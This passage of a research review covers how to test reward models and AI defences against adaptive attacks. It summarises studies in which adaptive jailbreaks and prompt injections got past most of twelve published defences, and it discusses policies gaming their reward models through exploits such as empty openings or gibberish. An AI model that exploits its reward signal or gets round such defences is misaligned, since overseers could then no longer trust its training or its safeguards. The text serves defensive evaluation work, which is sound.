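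Under AutoAttack, the added layers appeared to triple classifier A's robustness. The automatically designed attack removed the layer that hid the gradient, and the gain disappeared. In the fourth row, the designed attack did little better than AutoAttack under the normal limit of at most three seconds per image, but it broke most of the defence when given 30 seconds.

The designed attacks fooled between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack on ten of the 24 defences. On five leading adversarially trained classifiers, the two differed by at most 0.1 points. Either AutoAttack had already measured these models well, or the tool that designed the attacks lacked the building blocks for a better one, a limit that Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Experts could still do slightly better in some cases. One defence handled 3.1 per cent of images correctly under the automated attack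 and none under Tramèr's hand-made attack.

### Searching for attack settings

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to world-model agents, which learn to predict their surroundings and use those predictions to choose actions. An attacker slightly alters the images the agent sees while it plays a game or controls a simulated body. WMAttack chooses among five ready-made attacks, four of them from AutoAttack, and adjusts settings such as the size of the alteration and the number of optimisation steps. Unlike Yao and colleagues' tool, it does not change the agent's network or design new loss functions.

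Each trial requires running the agent through whole episodes, so the search can run only a few trials. It starts with settings that worked on tasks where the agent's internal states behaved similarly. A language model then proposes new settings based on how much damage each trial caused, how long it took and how much the results varied.

On 26 Atari games, WMAttack caused an average normalised loss of reward of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for random settings and 0.50 for an earlier feedback-driven method. On 20 simulated control tasks, the figures were 0.68, 0.35 and 0.32. WMAttack also ran for longer, about twice as long on the control tasks. In a separate Atari experiment, the complete method caused a loss of 0.67 and a version without the warm start or the feedback caused 0.62, so the evidence that these two components explain the large gains is weak. The best type of attack differed between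 the Atari games and the control tasks, so a tester who had picked a single type in advance would have underestimated the damage on some tasks.

WMAttack reuses settings from earlier attacks, not the altered images. Reusing settings might suit reward models, since finished exploits carry over unevenly between them. A tester could start Adv-RM with the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on a similar reward model and still let the attacker find new answers. No one appears to have tested how much this would save.

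### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers began defending language models, many went back to testing with fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to help with something harmful, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, using known attacks or weak searches that took no account of the defence.

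Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. Against two defences that rely on wording in the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent with the benchmark's fixed attacks to over 95 per cent with adaptive ones. Against one that trains the model on known attacks, it rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Adaptive attacks got past the most resistant of four filters 71 per cent of the time. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence.

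Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust. Evaluators can only try hard to break it and fail. Automated searches are not enough for this. In a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human participants, taken together, succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans, since more than 500 people took part in the competition, but it shows that the search missed attacks. The researchers also checked successful attacks by hand, because attacks can fool the models that grade them.

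### Which lessons hold for reward models

The warning about fixed sets holds for reward models. Li and colleagues' retrained versions of Omni-Judge rejected nearly all the known strings, but some versions accepted almost every string from other model families. The searches on Omni-Judge and the Qwen process reward model support the warning about failed attacks. There is also a small parallel to the human advantage, since Wang and colleagues uncovered a stronger bias when they reworded one of their pipeline's findings by hand in broader terms.

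Another lesson concerns training. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise, and that adversarial training of image classifiers worked only when the attack ran inside the training loop. The training problem is then

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,c)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $c$ its correct label and $\delta$ a change no larger than $\epsilon$. For each batch of images, the inner maximisation finds the most damaging changes to the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the result. The network keeps facing new attacks as it changes. Even so, the protection covers only the kinds of attack that the inner search uses.

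Reward models seem to follow the same rule. Tamber and colleagues made new edits during training, but only one per answer, and a search that could make hundreds still broke the trained models. Adv-RM used a much stronger search but ran it only between rounds of retraining. One exception is Qwen3-30B, where retraining on a fixed pool of strings protected the model well against strings from other model families.

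### Where the comparison breaks down

In the formula for images, the label $c$ stays the same whatever change the search makes. A typical limit lets each pixel change by 8 brightness levels out of 255, and a picture of a dog still shows a dog after any such change. Any label other than $c$ is therefore a mistake, and nobody has to inspect the altered images.

A policy can write anything, so a reward model has no such limit. The inner search would have to solve something like

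$$\max_{y}\;R_\theta(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y)\le b$$

where $b$ is the highest reference grade that still counts as bad. Someone or something must estimate $R_{\text{gold}}$ for every new answer, which makes strong attacks inside the training loop expensive and exposes them to the judge's own errors. Juneja and colleagues could train their generator and reward model together partly because reference solutions to mathematics problems gave them a cheap check.

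Tamber and colleagues argue that scoring models are nevertheless easier to test than chatbots. There is no clear boundary around the harmful things a chatbot might write, but a scoring model should never score a rejected answer above the chosen one. Testers can therefore check for a definite failure without defining harm, provided that their edits to the rejected answer do not fix what was wrong with it.

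The limit on changes also lets image researchers measure a common quantity, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Every attack gives an upper bound on that share, so a tester can run several attacks and count only the images on which all of them fail. Without a limit, a long enough search might find an exploit in almost any reward model, so it is more informative to measure how much searching was needed. Tamber and colleagues report the number of edits for this reason, but Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all.

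### Whether the policy is an adaptive attacker

A security test assumes an enemy who wants the defence to fail. Ordinary RLHF usually has no such enemy, but Tamber and colleagues still call the policy being trained an adaptive adversary, because it optimises against the reward model and may exploit its weaknesses. The policy can submit thousands of answers to the reward model the developer is actually using, and it changes in response to each score. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty openings that fool judges because an ordinary policy began writing them, though nobody had set out to attack the judge.

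The best evidence on the other side comes from Bukharin and colleagues. Their attacker and their ordinary policy started from the same chat model and learned by the same algorithm, so the main difference was what the training rewarded. Ordinary training rewards a good answer as much as an exploit with the same score. In the simulation, the attacker met the strict criterion for an exploit on nearly every prompt, while the over-optimised policy rarely did. Even under the looser criterion, which only requires the two models to rank a pair differently, the policy reached only about 8 per cent.

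That result also has limits. The policy trained for only 150 steps, and a short search that finds few exploits is weak evidence that few exist, whether an attacker or a policy does the searching. The strict criterion counts only very bad answers, so it would miss a policy that made most of its answers slightly worse. By the looser criterion, over-optimisation succeeded more often on the real reward models than in the simulation.

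Wang and colleagues give another reason for doubt. A policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because text with those biases is very different from what the policy normally writes. The same is true of much of the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

If each attempt has probability $p$ of producing an exploit, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Guo and colleagues apply this formula to batches of attack settings, but it applies equally to a policy's answers. Suppose a policy writes 40,000 answers during training. If it initially produces an exploit once in 100,000 answers, it has about a 33 per cent chance of writing at least one that training can reinforce. If the initial rate is one in a billion, the chance is 0.004 per cent.

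But $p$ does not stay fixed during training. If a mild version of a fault already raises the score, training makes it more common, which makes more extreme versions more likely to appear. A policy that gains from a few bullet points can move step by step to answers consisting only of lists. Triple spacing is harder to reach this way. In Wang and colleagues' search, the attributes that led to it were typos and doubled words. These lowered the score, so a policy in training would have moved away from them and would have had to find triple spacing without those intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues think it is hard to predict which biases will appear during training and that developers should look for unlikely ones too.

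Much of the disagreement comes from using "adaptive attacker" in two senses. Like the attackers in security research, the policy adapts to the reward model it faces, but it does not search for the worst possible failure. A reward model that fails a strong tailored attack may therefore still be good enough for a short training run with a strict KL penalty. If outsiders can submit text for scoring, some may be deliberate attackers, and the security standard applies in full.

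The Qwen process reward model shows that resisting a tailored attack does not guarantee safe training either. A developer who relies on a tailored attack should therefore also train an ordinary policy against the reward model for longer than planned and have people or an independent judge check the policy's answers.

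## Comparing reward models when each faces its own attack

A developer choosing between reward models wants to know which is hardest to exploit. A fixed exploit set gives every model the same inputs, but if those inputs came from a search on one model, the set favours the models least like that one. Running a separate search on each model avoids this bias, but each model then faces different inputs, and one may look robust only because the search worked badly on it.

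### An invented example with three models

Suppose a tester runs a search on reward model A that produces one bad answer to each of 100 prompts, and 90 of these answers fool A. The tester saves all 100 answers and tries them on models B and C, then runs a separate search on each of those models with the same prompts. Later, A's developer retrains A on the saved answers, and the tester tests it again with both the saved answers and a new search. All the numbers are invented.

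| Model | Success of the answers found on A | Success of a search on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 85% |
| C | 10% | 95% |
| A after retraining | 2% | 75% |

Of the three original models, C looks by far the safest on the fixed set and the weakest under its own search.

The 10 per cent means that ten answers written to fool A also fool C. C's developer has ten confirmed faults to examine and can expect C to withstand most attempts to reuse A's exploits. The figure does not show that C has fewer faults than A, because the answers came from a search for A's faults, not C's.

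The search found many faults in both B (85 per cent) and C (95 per cent). Both rates are minimums, since a better search might find more. To conclude that C is weaker than B, the tester must also have reason to think the search worked equally well on both. With only 100 prompts, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance, so A's 90 per cent does not distinguish it from B or C.

The 2 per cent shows that A has stopped accepting those particular answers. It is not comparable with C's 10 per cent, because only A was trained on the answers. On the fixed set, retraining seems to have removed 98 per cent of the successful attacks, but the new search succeeds only 17 per cent less often than the original one. The 17 per cent figure is more relevant to a developer about to train a policy against A.

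### Test items chosen against one model

Researchers studied this bias in language benchmarks before reward models became a common target. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) started with four test sets and 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. For each model, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representations. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

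Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80 and 90 per cent. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 per cent. The ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being ranked, all but the weakest models fell several places and none rose. Rankings can change at random when scores are close to chance, which may explain much of the instability, but random changes would not lower models' ranks so consistently.

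Phang and colleagues also found that filtering left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. An exploit set can have the same problem. If a tester collects answers because A's score contradicts the reference judgement, the judgement will be wrong on some of them, and these count against A even though A was right.

Editing questions to fool one model produces a similar bias. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) searched for word substitutions that made one language model answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then gave the edited questions to two other models. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives each model's accuracy.

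| Questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Edited to fool Qwen | 52% | 60% | 51% |
| Edited to fool Llama | 69% | 53% | 53% |
| Edited to fool Mistral | 68% | 64% | 47% |

Each model did worst on the questions edited to fool it. The Llama model came first on the questions edited to fool Qwen and tied for last on those edited to fool Llama. If each model is scored only on the questions edited to fool it, Qwen no longer leads Llama.

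In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) examines benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models in a selecting panel can answer. Li proves that voting on the panel cannot raise a model's score on the resulting benchmark if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. A model's vote matters only when the number of other panel models that answered correctly is exactly at the threshold, and the question is then kept only if the model got it wrong.

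On a programming benchmark, the average penalty for voting was 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the models on their answers to differently formatted prompts, which had not been used in the selection. Non-voting models were also affected when half of an eight-model panel came from their family. They scored 0.66 points lower, relative to unaffected models, than they did with a more varied panel.

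Using a panel of models reduces the bias because no single model decides which examples stay. When exploits are found on only one reward model, that model decides alone, so its penalty could be much larger. However, the model used in the search does not always do worst, as the context attacks in *JevAdvBench* showed.

These studies tested language models and decision models, but the selection works the same way for reward models. Anyone publishing an exploit set should therefore name the reward models used to select it and report results for those models and related ones separately. A set taken from Adv-RM's search would be biased against the target and in favour of the second reward model. Testers with exploits from several models can reduce these biases by scoring each model only on exploits found on unrelated ones. Even then, a model unlike all the others will tend to look better than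 it is.

Liu and colleagues avoided this bias in the new RewardHackBench pairs by writing the faulty answers without using any of the reward models under test.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

When each reward model faces its own attack search, the comparison depends on the searches being equivalent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks of chat models, but both conditions also apply to reward models.

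#### Procedure and starting prompts

Tamber and colleagues ran the same beam searches on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, all built on Llama models. The table gives success rates, with the average number of search steps in brackets. Failed searches count as 512 steps.

| Source of edits | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string changes | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
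| HotFlip | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Masked language model | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool with each of the three kinds of edits, so this result probably does not depend on the choice of search. The order of the other two models is less clear, because random edits took slightly more steps on the largest model than on the smallest, while HotFlip took far fewer. Running only one search would not have shown which of these differences depended on the search used.

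The prompts were also the same for every model. Tamber and colleagues dropped any prompt that at least one model already ranked wrongly, because it would have let the attacker succeed without searching.

This choice excludes the mistakes that models make without being attacked, so a tester should report ordinary accuracy alongside the attack results. The selected prompts also depend on which models are compared. Adding a weak model removes prompts for all of them, so rates from two studies with different lists of models may not be comparable even if the searches are identical.

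#### Effort and tuning

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. The original researchers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request when testing the new jailbreak, but had generated a single response when testing the older one. An attack that works on 1 per cent of attempts has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392, so the two figures do not show which jailbreak is better.

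The tester should fix the number of answers the search may submit for each prompt and state whether one success is enough to count the attack on that prompt as successful. Processor time is a poor measure of effort because a larger reward model takes longer to score each answer, so it would face fewer attempts in the same time. If the tester publishes the result of every attempt, others can recalculate the success rates for fewer attempts.

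The tester should tune the attack separately for each reward model, using the same number of trials for each and prompts that are left out of the final count. If the tester instead chose the best value of Adv-RM's weight $\lambda$ on one model and reused it on the rest, the first model would face a better-fitted attack and might look weaker for that reason.

#### Reference judgement

Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee equal treatment either, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models' exploits. Suppose an attack really succeeds on a share $a$ of attempts. The judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is then

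$$m = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge's true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ are $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ on one system and $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ on the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

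A tester can check for it by having people grade a random sample of each model's attempts, both successful and unsuccessful. The grades give estimates of $t$ and $f$ for each model, which the tester can use to solve the formula for the true rate, $a=(m-f)/(t-f)$. With the numbers above, both corrected rates are 50 per cent. The correction becomes unreliable when $t$ and $f$ are close, because the judge barely distinguishes successes from failures.

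### Why Adv-RM's success rates are not a ranking

Adv-RM's human-judged success rates, which ranged from 79 to 100 per cent, are not a reliable ranking of its three targets because the searches were not equivalent. Bukharin and colleagues could not use the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the second reward model when it was the target, so they used an in-house model for that search.

The linear example from earlier shows how much this choice can matter. Let $\rho$ be the dot product of the target's error direction and the second model's, so that a higher $\rho$ means that they share more error. A search that maximises the difference between the two scores then raises the target's score by

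$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The gain is 0.57 with $\rho=0.36$ and 0.32 with a more closely related second model and $\rho=0.8$. If success requires a gain of 0.5, the attack always works at $\rho=0.36$ and never at $\rho=0.8$, although the target is equally faulty in both cases. Adv-RM's actual reward is more complicated but has the same tendency, which may partly explain why the two Nemotron models, each paired with another NVIDIA model, looked harder to attack.

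The judges also disagree about which of the two Nemotron models is easier to fool. The human annotators' results suggest that the smaller one is slightly easier, while the results from both language-model judges suggest that the larger one is. The experiment provides good evidence that all three models have serious faults, but very little evidence about which is the most robust. To rank them, the tester would need to attack every target with the same group of second models, none closely related to any target, and have people check enough results from each.

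### A combined test

A fixed set, a matrix of transfers and new searches answer different questions, so a developer can use all three.

| Test | What it checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exploit set | Whether known faults are present or have returned | A few thousand scores per model |
| Matrix of transfers | Which faults several models share | One search per model, then scoring |
| New search after each defence | Whether a search can still find faults in the changed model | A day or more on one high-end processor for a beam search, and far more for a trained attacker |

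The fixed set works best as a regression test, which checks that a new version of a model has not regained an old fault. The source of the exploits matters little for this purpose, but the developer should keep whole types of exploit out of training, not just individual examples. Liu and colleagues showed why when they edited the final layer of eight reward models to make them less sensitive to selected faults in RewardHackBench. On unseen pairs with those faults, the models' gold-preference rates rose by 15 to 36 points. On the remaining faults, the changes ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 4. Testing only on unseen examples of the selected faults would have made the repair look much more general than it was.

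To build the matrix, a tester searches for exploits on each model separately, then scores each exploit on all the other models. Each exploit should be paired with a sound answer, the same one for every model, so that the tester can compare how the models rank the two rather than compare raw scores. An exploit that works on most models probably reflects a shared fault and belongs in the fixed set. The matrix also provides the transfer check that exposes a faulty search.

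*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides a full matrix of this kind for AI agents. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more robust models, succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks found on vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable ones. If reward models behave similarly, the exploits most worth reusing would come from the models hardest to break, but no one appears to have tested this.

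Nearly all the compute for the matrix goes into the searches. Beam searches on eight reward models, at 24 hours each on a single H100, would take eight days. Testing 500 exploits from each model on the other seven would then require only 28,000 scores, less than a quarter of the number one failed beam search can use on a single answer. People need to grade each exploit only once, because the reference grade depends on the answer and not on the reward model.

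The fixed set is enough when a reward model does badly on it. If the model prefers invented legal authorities to real ones, a developer who needs legal answers can reject it without running a search. The fixed set is also enough to check that a software update hasn't changed a model's behaviour on known faults. If the reward model will only choose among a few answers from a policy that won't train against it, people can inspect a sample of its choices, which tests the actual use more directly than an adversarial search would.

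A good result on the fixed set is not enough to rank models or to approve one that a policy will train against. It is weakest as evidence after a defence that used the set or similar exploits. The developer should then try any exploits already found on other models, since a high success rate would show, without a new search, that the defence had failed. If those exploits fail too, the developer should run a new search on the changed model, with at least as large a budget as the search on the original.
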